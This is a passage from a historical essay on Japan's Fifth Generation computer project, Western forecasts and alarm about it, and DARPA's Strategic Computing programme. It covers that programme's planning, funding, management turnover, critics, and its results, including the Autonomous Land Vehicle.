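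Feigenbaum and McCorduck's prediction about partial success is the most useful one to check, because its condition was met. ICOT built its parallel machines, but Japan did not come to lead the world's information business. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had expected too much of ICOT's engineers, and they had also overestimated how much partial success would benefit Japan.

They were more accurate about America's lead, which they said the country was losing "at the rate of one day per day". Taken literally, this meant that Japan would draw level by 1986. Kahaner's 1992 assessment suggests that Japanese companies caught up in skill, though perhaps some years late. By then the skill was less valuable than the book had assumed, because expert systems had disappointed many of their buyers.

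The book may also be one source of the "billion-dollar" figure still attached to the project. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million and expected industry to match or perhaps double that, for a total of $900 million to $1.35 billion. The $450 million estimate was roughly right at later exchange rates, but the project's budget of about 54 billion yen came entirely from MITI.

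Other forecasts are harder to score. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He quoted its descriptions of a robot that would bathe old people and never tire of their stories, and of a newspaper that would learn its reader's interests by watching what made the reader laugh. Neither was on sale by the mid-1990s, but the passages he quoted gave no date. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also thought that the smart weapons of 1982 would look like wind-up toys beside those possible a decade later, but only "if" somebody applied intelligent systems to defence, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

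### Cooler readings

McCarthy, the creator of Lisp, separated two goals that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had treated as one. He called building parallel machines for logic programming a "straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that ICOT would succeed. But he doubted that ten years was long enough to make the intelligent processing of knowledge the main use of computers. ICOT had not clearly defined the applications or the level of intelligence it wanted, and some of its goals required scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule.

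McCarthy's example was common sense, his own field. The gardener's program described earlier would recommend a new pot for a plastic plant with yellow leaves, because nobody had written a rule about plastic. When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He added that the subject probably didn't suit engineers on a three-year loan from computer companies.

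Both of McCarthy's main forecasts were correct, but the engineering was less straightforward than he expected. ICOT had to replace Prolog with a new language, and McCarthy did not foresee that ordinary processors would overtake ICOT's specialized machines.

McCarthy also argued, in his 1983 draft for *Reason*, that the United States should not respond with a project like Apollo. He wrote that Apollo's managers had a fairly precise plan for the whole project and needed no new scientific discoveries to carry it out, so they could push everything in the plan and cut everything else. He thought doing this in AI would be "disastrous", because nobody could predict which research would turn out to matter. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and funders to choose among the proposals. That system suited established scientists like him, but he also had an independent reason to favor it,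 since he thought new ideas mattered more in AI than systematic work on existing ones.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book called for an Apollo project. Weizenbaum thought it did, while McCarthy praised Feigenbaum and McCorduck for being careful on this point. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Feigenbaum and McCorduck listed five options: doing nothing, forming industrial consortia, starting a joint venture with Japan, concentrating on software, and setting up a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly favoured the laboratory.

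Weizenbaum expected Japan to build "some remarkable hardware" but nothing radically ahead of American designs, which is close to what happened. He spent most of his review attacking the future that the book recommended, but he also pointed to AI's record of predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, wrote that machines could already think, learn and create. Garvey recalls that they also predicted a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By 1983 that forecast was about fifteen years overdue, and no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Anyone assessing ICOT's ten-year schedule could have first considered how such earlier forecasts had turned out.

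The British philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, expected solid progress in several core areas of AI over the next decade whether or not ICOT succeeded, because researchers in various countries were already working on them. If she was right, no single national project would decide the future of the field. David Warren (1982) had already discussed the Western reaction in *A view of the fifth generation and its impact*, a personal assessment of the project for *AI Magazine*. Warren had helped to write the first Prolog compiler, so he knew ICOT's chosen technology well.

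In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, the linguist J. Marshall Unger (1987) doubted that Western observers had understood why Japan wanted AI. According to the publisher's description, reproduced on AbeBooks, Japanese researchers cared less about "economic coups" than about a more basic problem, which for Unger was the Japanese writing system. It combines two sets of phonetic signs with many characters of Chinese origin, called kanji. The government approved 1,850 kanji for everyday use after the Second World War, too many for each to have its own key on a keyboard, so Japanese was expensive to type, store and print on a computer. Unger thought the project's supporters hoped that enough computing power would remove this handicap.

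In the chapter *The Price of Tradition*, Unger pointed out that any native speaker could learn to write Japanese in roman letters within a few hours, at almost no cost in equipment. He also distrusted the usual evidence of Japan's strength in education. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had cited newspaper circulation as a sign of a national "passion" for knowledge, but Unger mentioned people who subscribed to newspapers after the war to hide from their neighbours that they couldn't read.

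Unger's explanation fits the early talk of computers that anyone could use without training, but it fits ICOT's work less well because ICOT soon concentrated on parallel inference. Ordinary technology was also reducing the typing problem. Toshiba had brought out the JW-10, the first Japanese word processor, in the late 1970s. Unger's point about motives still matters for forecasting, because if a government starts a project because its country is weak in some area, the project is poor evidence that the country is about to dominate that area.

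### How the forecasts went wrong

Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited ICOT in August 1982 and found forty researchers sitting at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger computer elsewhere. Some came from companies that had lent them only under pressure from MITI and thought the project would embarrass Japan. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported all this but were more impressed by the director, Fuchi. When his hardware team proposed a two-year schedule for its first machine, he angrily told them to try to do it in eighteen months.

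ICOT's first workstation ran in December 1983, about nineteen months after that meeting. If this was the machine Fuchi meant, Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right to trust ICOT to build hardware quickly. They were wrong to be as confident about its other aims. After reporting the plan for a new generation of computers, they added their own prediction that "those machines are going to be intelligent". Schlossstein went further, writing in August 1983 that Japan already "leads the way" in AI, when ICOT did not yet have a working machine of its own. The idea was common enough that the American computer scientist Alan Perlis joked that September, "If a computer understands English, it must be Japanese," as *Challenges in Generating the Next Computer Generation* records.

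Japan's success in other industries made its aims in AI easier to believe. Schlossstein listed cars, steel, televisions, video recorders and memory chips, and added AI at the end. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also expected AI to develop as cars had, from the first Benz to the Honda Civic. But Japanese companies had won these markets by making existing products better or more cheaply. The comparison with cars worked only if expert systems were already the equivalent of the first Benz and just had to be mass-produced. McCarthy thought essential parts, such as common sense, still had to be discovered, and skill in manufacturing does not help much with discovery.

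Japan's record was also much weaker in software than in hardware. *Toward the Future*, an MIT working paper on Japanese software production, found that the country's joint research projects had produced only "limited results" since the late 1960s. In 1984 a senior MITI official connected the Fifth Generation project with a software crisis in Japan, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned online history. Feigenbaum and McCorduck knew that Japan had little experience in software innovation or knowledge engineering, but they expected ICOT's young researchers to overcome this inexperience.

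Many of the experts who raised the alarm also stood to gain from it. Feigenbaum led a major AI group and had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, as Weizenbaum pointed out. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used the threat deliberately. DARPA had cut AI budgets in the 1970s after researchers failed to deliver on their promises, and Garvey thinks Feigenbaum saw that fear of Japan could win funding when promises no longer did. In 1981 Feigenbaum praised the project in a keynote speech in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments, at his own expense, to warn about it.

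This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Feigenbaum doubted his own warnings. He had worked on expert systems since 1965 and paid for his own tour, so he may simply have believed them. A conflict of interest can also distort forecasts without anyone being dishonest. Governments had to ask AI researchers whether Japan was a threat, but those researchers would receive much of the money for a response, and the most worried among them had the most reason to speak up. McCarthy observed at the time that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their governments. In December 1983, *New applications raise social and legal issues* (Roberts, 1983), a trade magazine article, reported a "sudden influx of funding" for AI. Garvey quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered that programme a success because "We've got the money."

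McCarthy thought journalists had their own reasons to make the threat sound large. He believed that interest in AI followed a seven-year cycle and that the press, tired of the energy crisis, was ready for a new alarm. In notes at the end of his draft, he wrote that journalists like to hold a reader's attention by threatening him with death.

American hostility towards Japan made such stories easier to sell. *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009), a study of "Yellow Peril" fears in the United States between about 1980 and 1993, attributes them to economic anxiety, Reagan's economic policies, party politics, a media war and the end of the Cold War. Shortly after Reagan left office in 1989, a poll found that Americans saw Japan as a greater threat than the Soviet Union. The poll came several years after the AI alarm, and the end of the Cold War cannot explain what people feared in 1983, but some of the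 hostility already existed by then. Schlossstein began his review with the nineteenth-century Japanese slogan "Rich Country, Strong Army" and described Japan's wars and conquests before discussing its cars and computers.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote admiringly about Japan and preferred to call its challenge an opportunity for America. Their admiration led them to much the same forecast as people who were hostile to Japan. Both groups saw the Japanese as an exceptionally determined people who would achieve whatever they planned, so asking whether ICOT's particular plan was feasible seemed less necessary.

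### Whether there was a threat at all

In a 2019 *Pacific Historical Review* article, Garvey describes the Fifth Generation project as the first large national AI project free of military influence and corporate profit motives. Its plans included no commercial products, but American experts presented it as an economic threat, and policymakers in many countries believed them. Garvey links the project's later reputation as a failure to a broader shift from state-funded science to privatised research.

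There is good evidence that the project was open. McCarthy reported that ICOT welcomed foreign scientists, held conferences in English and published an English-language journal. But Garvey separates the project too sharply from commercial motives. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted the Japanese announcement as saying the project would give the country "bargaining power", and eight large companies supported ICOT. Evan Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the project as an effort by MITI to overtake the American computer industry. Most likely, MITI paid for shared research and hoped Japanese companies would eventually benefit. This is a common aim of industrial policy and did not amount to a plan to dominate the world economy.

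Garvey also objects that many Americans later claimed to have seen through the threat from the start, while nobody held the Western programmes to the same standard as the Japanese one. McCarthy and Weizenbaum could fairly claim this foresight, since they had set out their doubts in 1983. Roland and Shiman, whose book Garvey recommends, did later examine Strategic Computing in detail.

### In defence of the alarm

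A defender of the alarm could reply that nobody in 1983 knew how the project would turn out. Expert systems had begun to produce results that companies would pay for, and Japan had overtaken America in car production. A government may reasonably insure itself against an unlikely disaster. The most it should spend on a response is the chance of the disaster, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of that loss the response would prevent. To use invented figures, if there were a 5% chance of losing $100 billion, a programme that would prevent a fifth of the loss would be worth up to $1 billion, about what Strategic Computing cost. Forecasters could therefore think the threat very unlikely and still support the spending.

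But the answer depends as much on *r* as on *p*. If the missing discoveries could not be scheduled, as McCarthy argued, a crash programme might prevent only a fiftieth of the loss, and would then be worth $100 million. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the odds of Japanese success were "better than they might at first seem", but gave no figure that governments could use in this calculation.

Money raised because of a mistaken forecast can still pay for good research. Whether it did here depends on what each programme built and on what the same researchers would have done with ordinary grants. The alarm also had a drawback. McCarthy complained that the hope of quick applications had drawn too many students away from basic research in the United States and Britain, and a race against Japan was likely to strengthen that hope.

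A third defence is that the warning may have led Western governments to respond in time, in which case Japan's failure to dominate would not show that the danger was imaginary. This could apply to forecasts about market share, but not to forecasts about what ICOT's own machines would do. American spending did not stop ICOT from working on common sense or lead it to design special processors. The workstations that overtook those processors also owed little to the alarm. They used simpler, faster chip designs that grew partly out of research Berkeley and Stanford had begun by 1981.

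## Strategic Computing: the plan, the money and the management

Strategic Computing was DARPA's answer to the Japanese challenge, but Robert Kahn, who conceived it, had wanted more money for computer research before Japan announced its plans. Kahn, who had worked with Vinton Cerf on the rules that let computer networks exchange data, took over DARPA's computing office in August 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. The federal share of American spending on computer research had fallen from about two-thirds in the 1950s to 15%. By 1982 his office's budget had recovered to $82 million, which Kahn still thought too little. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances, and that researchers could make them with enough funding.

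Robert Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, became DARPA's director in July 1981 and planned to stay exactly four years. At Goddard he had taken a week to approve a new parallel computer, which NASA then took six years to buy. He thought DARPA paid for too many university studies that never became products.

Kahn and Cooper agreed that DARPA should spend several hundred million dollars on computing, but they disagreed about what the money was for. Roland and Shiman trace many of the programme's later troubles to that disagreement.

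### Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's products

In September 1982 Kahn proposed a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million. Most of the money would go to chips, supercomputers and AI software that could serve many purposes. Kahn expected no more than one or two military uses to make much progress in that time. Under this "technology push" approach, DARPA would develop the technology first and uses would follow. Kahn thought it pointless to specify the uses in advance, and liked to say that nobody could have asked the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

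Cooper told Kahn to try again, because he had to get the money from Congress and doubted that members would vote for a "technology base". He wanted demand pull, in which DARPA would choose a product and a date, then direct research towards it. Products would also give him a way to measure progress.

Kahn's second draft, from May 1983, included a diagram that later versions turned into a pyramid. Chips were at the bottom, followed by parallel computers made from them, AI functions such as vision and speech that would run on the computers, and military products that would use those functions. Kahn put his own aims, intelligent computers in general and a strong industry to build them, above the products. He now promised three products, but gave them only $130.5 million of the $689 million in the first phase.

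Cooper was still not satisfied. When Kahn went into hospital in the late summer of 1983, Cooper assigned the rewrite of the proposal to Lynn Conway, who had just joined Kahn's office from Xerox and was known for her work on chip design. She took a small team to the offices of BDM, a contractor preparing a bid to provide the programme's support services. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the milestones Cooper wanted, but only if the document carried no author's name.

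DARPA's plan of 28 October 1983 reversed Kahn's reasoning. The military products would determine which AI functions DARPA developed, the functions would determine the computers, and the computers would determine the chips. The products were a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

The vehicle shows how the pull was meant to work. Conway's team wanted it to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They estimated that this required an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so researchers would have to make them 70 to 140 times as fast. The requirements for vision and for the size of the computer also followed from the vehicle.

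The budget still followed Kahn's priorities:

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military products | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base (AI functions, computers, chips) | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Shared equipment, networks and services | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

The products received 12% of the money in the first year and 18% in the third, while the technology base received more than half throughout. DARPA expected spending on the technology base to peak in 1987 or 1988 and spending on products to peak later, near the end of the programme. The products were supposed to drive the research, but they would get most of their money after the research budget had started to shrink.

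DARPA's planners based their annual cost estimate partly on how many people the programme would need. They thought it required about ten new research communities for the technology and another five to ten for the products, each with at least a hundred professionals. That meant at least 1,500 to 2,000 people, at a cost of close to $150 million a year at the peak, or up to $100,000 per person. They estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

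Push and pull can work together if someone coordinates them, but the planners left two problems unsolved. First, an engineer who had to demonstrate a vehicle on a fixed date could hardly design it around a computer that did not exist. If he used parts already on the market, he would meet the date, but his vehicle would not drive the development of new computers. Second, the planners did not explain how a result in one layer would reach the people working in the next. To decide what DARPA should "push" and what it should "pull", they offered an "active planning timeline", a set of charts running to 1993. They added that the charts were not a closed schedule, since discoveries might change them. Cooper could therefore read the plan as a list of deliveries, while Kahn could read it as permission to explore.

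### How DARPA sold the programme

Cooper had good timing, because the Pentagon had money for new programmes. His friend and superior Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research, told him early on that President Reagan planned to double the defence budget in five years. Defence spending rose by 18% from 1981 to 1982, or 9% after inflation. John Alic gives these figures in *Computer technology*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology (2003), to correct Roland and Shiman's claim that Reagan almost doubled defence spending in his first year.

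Computer researchers were the easiest people to persuade, because DARPA was offering new money and leaving their existing grants alone. Many had also helped to shape the proposal. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon later said of Kahn's office, IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves". Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's computer science laboratory, kept a seating plan from the dinner at a 1980 DARPA meeting and marked everyone on it with a connection to MIT. These close ties make it hard to say whether the government or the researchers did more of the steering. The researchers knew the field better than any official could, but they would also receive the money.

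Cooper used Japan mainly to persuade Congress. Edward Feigenbaum testified about the Japanese threat, and in April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to it. Battista recommended giving the programme substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for its first year. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong track, but Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, and said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material. Reagan signed the defence appropriation that contained the programme on 8 December 1983.

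This is stronger evidence than anything known about Feigenbaum's motives. The official who requested the money did not believe the forecast that helped him get it. He did believe in the programme and may have thought Congress would reach the right decision for the wrong reason. But members of Congress who voted for it to stop Japan had no reason to look closely at whether its parts fitted together. The Good Science Project's essay on the programme's three military applications gives a more favourable account of Cooper, arguing that he also knew research was uncertain but understood that DARPA had to promise specific products to get a larger computing budget.

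Cooper and DeLauer had also asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, to study military uses of the new computers. DARPA paid for the study, and one of its programme managers, Ronald Ohlander, served as executive secretary. The board endorsed the products in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money. Two members dissented. Robert Everett, who had helped build the Whirlwind computer, thought the services needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360, thought DARPA was favouring glamorous projects over achievable ones. He recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. His approach was better, at least for hardware, as ordinary workstations overtook ICOT's special machines a few years later.

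### The computer professionals' objection

The most organised opposition came from people who built computers. In October 1981 some researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started an electronic discussion group about nuclear war. It became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which was incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced his plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Severo Ornstein, a leading member, had worked with Kahn on the winning bid to build the ARPANET. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces how the group's idea of responsible computing changed up to 1992. In its first years the group concentrated on nuclear weapons and the computers that might control them.

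The first of CPSR's two objections to Strategic Computing was to machines that could decide to kill. Members expected the Army's vehicle, officially for reconnaissance, to become a robot tank, and asked how it would recognise friendly troops or children in its path. They also argued that people working on chips or software for the programme would be contributing to such weapons, whatever their intentions.

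DARPA's October plan gave them grounds for the first fear. On its opening page, DARPA imagined "completely autonomous" land, sea and air vehicles that could carry out attack missions as well as reconnaissance. The management chapter covers budgets, contracts and evaluation but does not reserve any decisions for people.

The second objection was that the software would not be reliable enough. Ornstein said AI had been full of "false promises and hype". A program that controlled a missile defence would be enormous and certainly contain errors, and nobody could test it under real conditions before a war. Jacky, one of the critics, made this case in *The Atlantic* in June 1985. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a list of his writings, he believes it was the first article in a popular publication to explain why software would be a serious problem for missile defence.

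DARPA's planners had described such a failure themselves. In a recent war, a computer-controlled radar was supposed to follow every aircraft it detected. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent planes in groups of four that split up as they came over the horizon. The radar aimed at the middle of the group and lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to correct the software. The planners concluded that the armed forces needed adaptable computers. CPSR could draw the opposite conclusion, since a more adaptable machine can also surprise its owners, who may not have several days to correct it.

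The planners also had a point, because a commander who refuses to use intelligent software is left with rigid software, which had just failed. This is a reasonable argument for a better radar, which people can switch off if it works badly, but a much weaker one for a system that has to respond to a nuclear attack within minutes. The planners named missile defence as an extreme case in which the forces would probably have to rely almost completely on machines, and acknowledged that the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

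CPSR seems never to have received a direct official answer. The closest was an exchange at a Senate hearing on missile defence, where Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked Cooper whether a president would have time to decide before the system fired. Cooper called the question hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you".

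Cooper agreed with the critics that missile defence would not work, at least in his lifetime. He moved as much of DARPA's research on it as he could to a new office outside the agency. This separated Strategic Computing from the most frightening use of its technology, and the criticism gradually died down, although the question of what a machine should be allowed to decide remained unsettled. Inside the Pentagon, CPSR's opposition had helped the programme, because officers took it as a sign that the research might produce useful weapons.

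### A succession of managers

Strategic Computing's most original aim was to make the parts of the pyramid fit together, and this depended on management. Roland and Shiman counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

Kahn kept the plan in his head. He gave colleagues a grid with types of computer along one side and sizes of contract along the other, from about $50,000 to more than $1 million, and encouraged them to fill it in. One colleague said that Kahn hands you the brush and the fence and paints one board. This approach suited research that might change direction at any time, but his staff could not connect their projects to an overall design they had never seen.

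Cooper wanted regular reviews, milestones and contracts open to competition. The managers of the programme's twelve parts prepared written plans and presented them at monthly meetings, so each at least knew what the others were doing. DARPA signed 39 research contracts in the first year. In July 1984 Cooper moved the programme from Kahn's office into his own, and in November he created a separate office for applications. The new office gave the military products an advocate in Clinton Kelly, who managed the vehicle project, but it also separated them administratively from most of the research they were supposed to drive.

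Cooper and his aide Charles Buffalano, who had worked for him at NASA, thought DARPA could learn from how NASA ran large projects. Buffalano once took Kahn to Goddard to see its methods, but after hearing how DARPA worked, Goddard's chief scientist told them that DARPA had the better system. NASA's methods were good at bringing together millions of parts that engineers knew how to make, but many of the parts Strategic Computing needed had yet to be invented.

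Conway saw the programme as a process and planned to coordinate it through panels, working groups and electronic messages. She hoped researchers could follow the changing timelines on their own screens. But her title, assistant director for Strategic Computing, left unclear whether she worked for Kahn or for Cooper. Cooper had encouraged the confusion by dealing with her directly while Kahn was in hospital, and he called the result "creative tension". For the first half of 1984 she and Kahn fought for control and nobody really led the programme. Cooper then moved her to the applications office, away from most of the research she had hoped to coordinate.

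Ohlander tried a more modest approach in AI, where he managed many of the contracts. He wanted some contractors to develop separate pieces and others to combine them into working systems. In computer vision, Carnegie Mellon was to combine the pieces. This gave someone a contractual duty to make the pieces fit, which the October plan had not done. But the approach covered only part of the pyramid and needed a manager who understood all the pieces, and Ohlander left during the turnover of the mid-1980s.

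The three people who had shaped the plan were gone about two years after DARPA published it, with eight years still to run. Cooper left in July 1985, as he had always said he would, Kahn left in September, and Conway went to the University of Michigan the same year. Between Cooper's arrival and the end of the programme, DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting.

Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, succeeded Kahn. In June 1986 a single new office under Amarel replaced the computing and applications offices. This ended the separation that Cooper had created, but by then there was less money. In late 1985 Congress had passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law to reduce the federal deficit, which effectively ended the defence build-up. Cuts in 1986 and 1987 hit Strategic Computing when its research budget was supposed to be approaching its peak. They were harder to absorb than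 cuts to a set of unrelated projects, because the programme's layers depended on one another and cancelling work on one could leave the next with nothing to build on. Amarel left in November 1987.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over and stayed for less than two years. He gave up the idea of advancing everything together. He thought DARPA should act like a surfer, waiting for a strong wave and then riding it, and he did not think AI was the next one. He cut its funding heavily, especially for expert systems. The 1983 plan could fairly be criticised for paying for fields that weren't ready, and his approach would have avoided that. But it also left no reason for a single programme that ran from chips to machine intelligence.

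### From machine intelligence to high-performance computing

Stephen Squires had the most lasting influence on what the programme became. He came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to manage the work on parallel computers. He later became the programme's chief scientist and, in June 1991, director of a new computing office. Squires wanted researchers to try many related designs and move forward in small steps, which he called "gray coding". He cared most about making computers faster by orders of magnitude, and progress in speed was much easier to demonstrate than in intelligence.

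He also had another programme to move the work into. In the spring of 1983 several federal agencies had agreed, through a White House-sponsored committee, to exchange information on high-speed computing. By the end of the decade this had become a joint programme on fast computers and networks, and Congress passed a law to support it in 1991. The programme aimed to solve "grand challenges", mostly very large scientific calculations. It absorbed Strategic Computing after about 1990, as Alic describes. DARPA kept the parallel computers, dropped much of the AI and did little to publicise the change.

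Whether this was good management depends on which half of the 1983 plan is used to judge it. Kahn had always said that researchers must change course as they learn, and the programme's managers did so, keeping what worked and dropping what did not. By Cooper's standard, DARPA had promised particular products by particular dates, and replacing a goal does not count as reaching it. The essayist Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that the technology was not ready for many of the goals. If so, better managers might have found this out sooner, but they could not have delivered machine intelligence by 1993.

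DARPA's final account for Strategic Computing came to $1,000,417,775.68, on top of what it was already spending on computer research. That averages about $100 million a year over ten years, two-thirds of the peak the planners had in mind. The accountants could trace the money to the last cent, but nobody produced a comparable account of the results. In the October plan, DARPA had promised detailed evaluations of every part of the programme but set no test for the whole. For instance, it would test new computers on standard programs and compare pilots in mock combat with and without their electronic assistant.

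In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined DARPA's work on high-performance computing. It credited the agency with advances but criticised it for supplying researchers with too narrow a range of machines and giving too little support to software. The criticism was useful, but it concerned the successor to Strategic Computing, and the GAO did not assess whether DARPA had delivered what it offered in 1983.

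DARPA also dropped Roland and Shiman's history, the closest thing to a final assessment of the programme. Squires had wanted the historians to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues. They insisted on using other evidence but never got full access to the agency's records. When Roland could not get an oral promise of the remaining money confirmed in writing, he ended the project early, and he and Duke University covered the shortfall. He had reason to be annoyed with DARPA, which may have affected his account, although many of the book's harshest details come from participants in the programme. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised but did produce some remarkable technology. They leave the overall judgement to their readers, and Alic was still unsure what to make of the programme after more than 300 pages.

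## What Strategic Computing built and what it failed to build

DARPA's October 1983 plan set targets, many with dates, for the separate parts of Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman traced what happened to most of these targets.

| Project | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h | Reached 20 km/h on a road; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
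| Pilot's Associate | Advise a fighter pilot in real time and understand spoken commands | Ran at a sixth of the necessary speed in a 1988 simulation; never entered service |
| Naval Battle Management | Assess threats and propose plans, using about 20,000 rules | Gave the Navy two useful planning and analysis systems |
| General-purpose expert systems | Apply 12,000 rules a second from a stock of 30,000 | No general tool; engineers still built each system for its task |
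| Computer vision | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 | DARPA had dropped this target by 1987 |
| Speech recognition | Recognise sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, spoken by anyone, by 1992 | Met or exceeded |
| Understanding written English | Handle questions and reports in ordinary English | Beat its targets for vocabulary and errors |
| Parallel computers | Run vision and reasoning programs many times faster | Working machines with thousands of processors, but hard to program |
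| Chip-making service | Give researchers quick access to chip factories | Succeeded, though finer chips came years late |

Clear targets alone do not explain why speech recognition succeeded and the land vehicle failed, because both had clear numerical targets.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle at a site near Denver. It was an eight-wheeled fibreglass box about three metres high, with a diesel engine, racks of computers and a video camera. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. Kelly, who managed the project at DARPA, had asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, and then "sort of added twenty percent" to their figures. They objected, and he settled on a schedule that they considered too hard, although he thought it was too easy.

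The vehicle drove by repeating a cycle:

1. The camera took a picture, and a program searched it for the two edges of the road.
2. The program calculated points midway between the edges and placed them on a three-dimensional grid of the ground ahead.
3. A second program compared these points with earlier ones. If they looked unreliable, it used stored data instead.
4. A third program compared the vehicle's position with the planned path and corrected the steering.

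The cycle took so long that the vehicle drove past the stretch of road it had analysed, and the software had to estimate where the path went next.

| Demonstration | What DARPA required | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of mostly straight paved road, using the camera for at least 75% of the way | Covered 1,016 m at about 3.5 km/h, 870 m of it using the camera |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on the straight and 3 km/h round a sharp curve; stop at a junction, turn round and repeat the course | Passed, though it often behaved erratically |
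| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

Another demonstration in June 1986 went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press a few weeks later. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, which wrote route-planning software for the project, tested the vehicle off-road. It became the first autonomous vehicle to drive round gullies, bushes and rock outcrops on a route that software had chosen from a digital map. DARPA claimed that even the vehicle's first run was a hundred times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle. But after three years its top speed on a road was a third of the plan's target for open country.

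### Why vision was the obstacle

People recognise a road without effort, which made the problem look easier than it was. The software relied on visual cues, such as the contrast between asphalt and the dirt beside it, and these cues kept changing. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the asphalt, and in autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the surface. Shadows and repair patches also caused errors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, working on the same problem with a smaller vehicle, found that their program sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because trunks have sharp edges. They had to mark the real road with masking tape.

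Maryland's researchers wrote one road-following program after another, and each worked only in some conditions. The first worked well in the laboratory but sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second treated the ground as flat, so it failed on hills. The third handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

In 1983 the planners expected faster computers to remove much of the difficulty. They estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million. They also cited a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would have to do the same analysis 15,000 times as fast, and in open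 country, which is much more complex than a corridor.

More speed would have made Maryland's fourth program usable, but identifying which edges in a picture belonged to the road required a better method. Roland and Shiman found that vision gained less from extra computing power than any other part of the AI research. The October plan still set dates for capabilities that depended on discoveries not yet made: simple terrain in 1986, matching landmarks to maps in 1988, complex terrain in 1990 and reconnaissance in 1992.

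### How demonstrations bent the research

DARPA added the May 1985 demonstration late in the planning, six months before the one originally planned as the first. It awarded the vision research contracts after the vehicle contract. Carnegie Mellon received its contract in January 1985, two others received theirs in August, and three more contractors joined in 1986. Martin Marietta therefore built the vehicle almost entirely from existing parts and methods.

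Martin Marietta's engineers had little time to make changes to the Autonomous Land Vehicle before its June 1986 demonstration, and they ran more than 400 tests in the last two months. They also had good reason to avoid risky software, because a public failure could have damaged the whole programme. DARPA had meant the vehicle to serve as a shared test bed as well, but outside researchers could seldom use it. Most wrote their programs for Unix, which Martin Marietta's computers did not run, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET. One subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so nobody could test it in a car park.

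The demonstrations did some good by forcing engineers to run 25,000 to 30,000 lines of code together on ten processors, which exposed faults that separate laboratory tests would have missed. When Martin Marietta fitted a device to turn the camera at bends, for example, the vehicle swerved from side to side until it left the road. By 1987 the engineers had also installed obstacle-detection software from Carnegie Mellon and Warp, a parallel computer that DARPA had paid the university to develop. Cooper had hoped for this from demand pull. But the demonstrations were so frequent and so public that engineers could not risk a failure, so they showed what they already knew would work.

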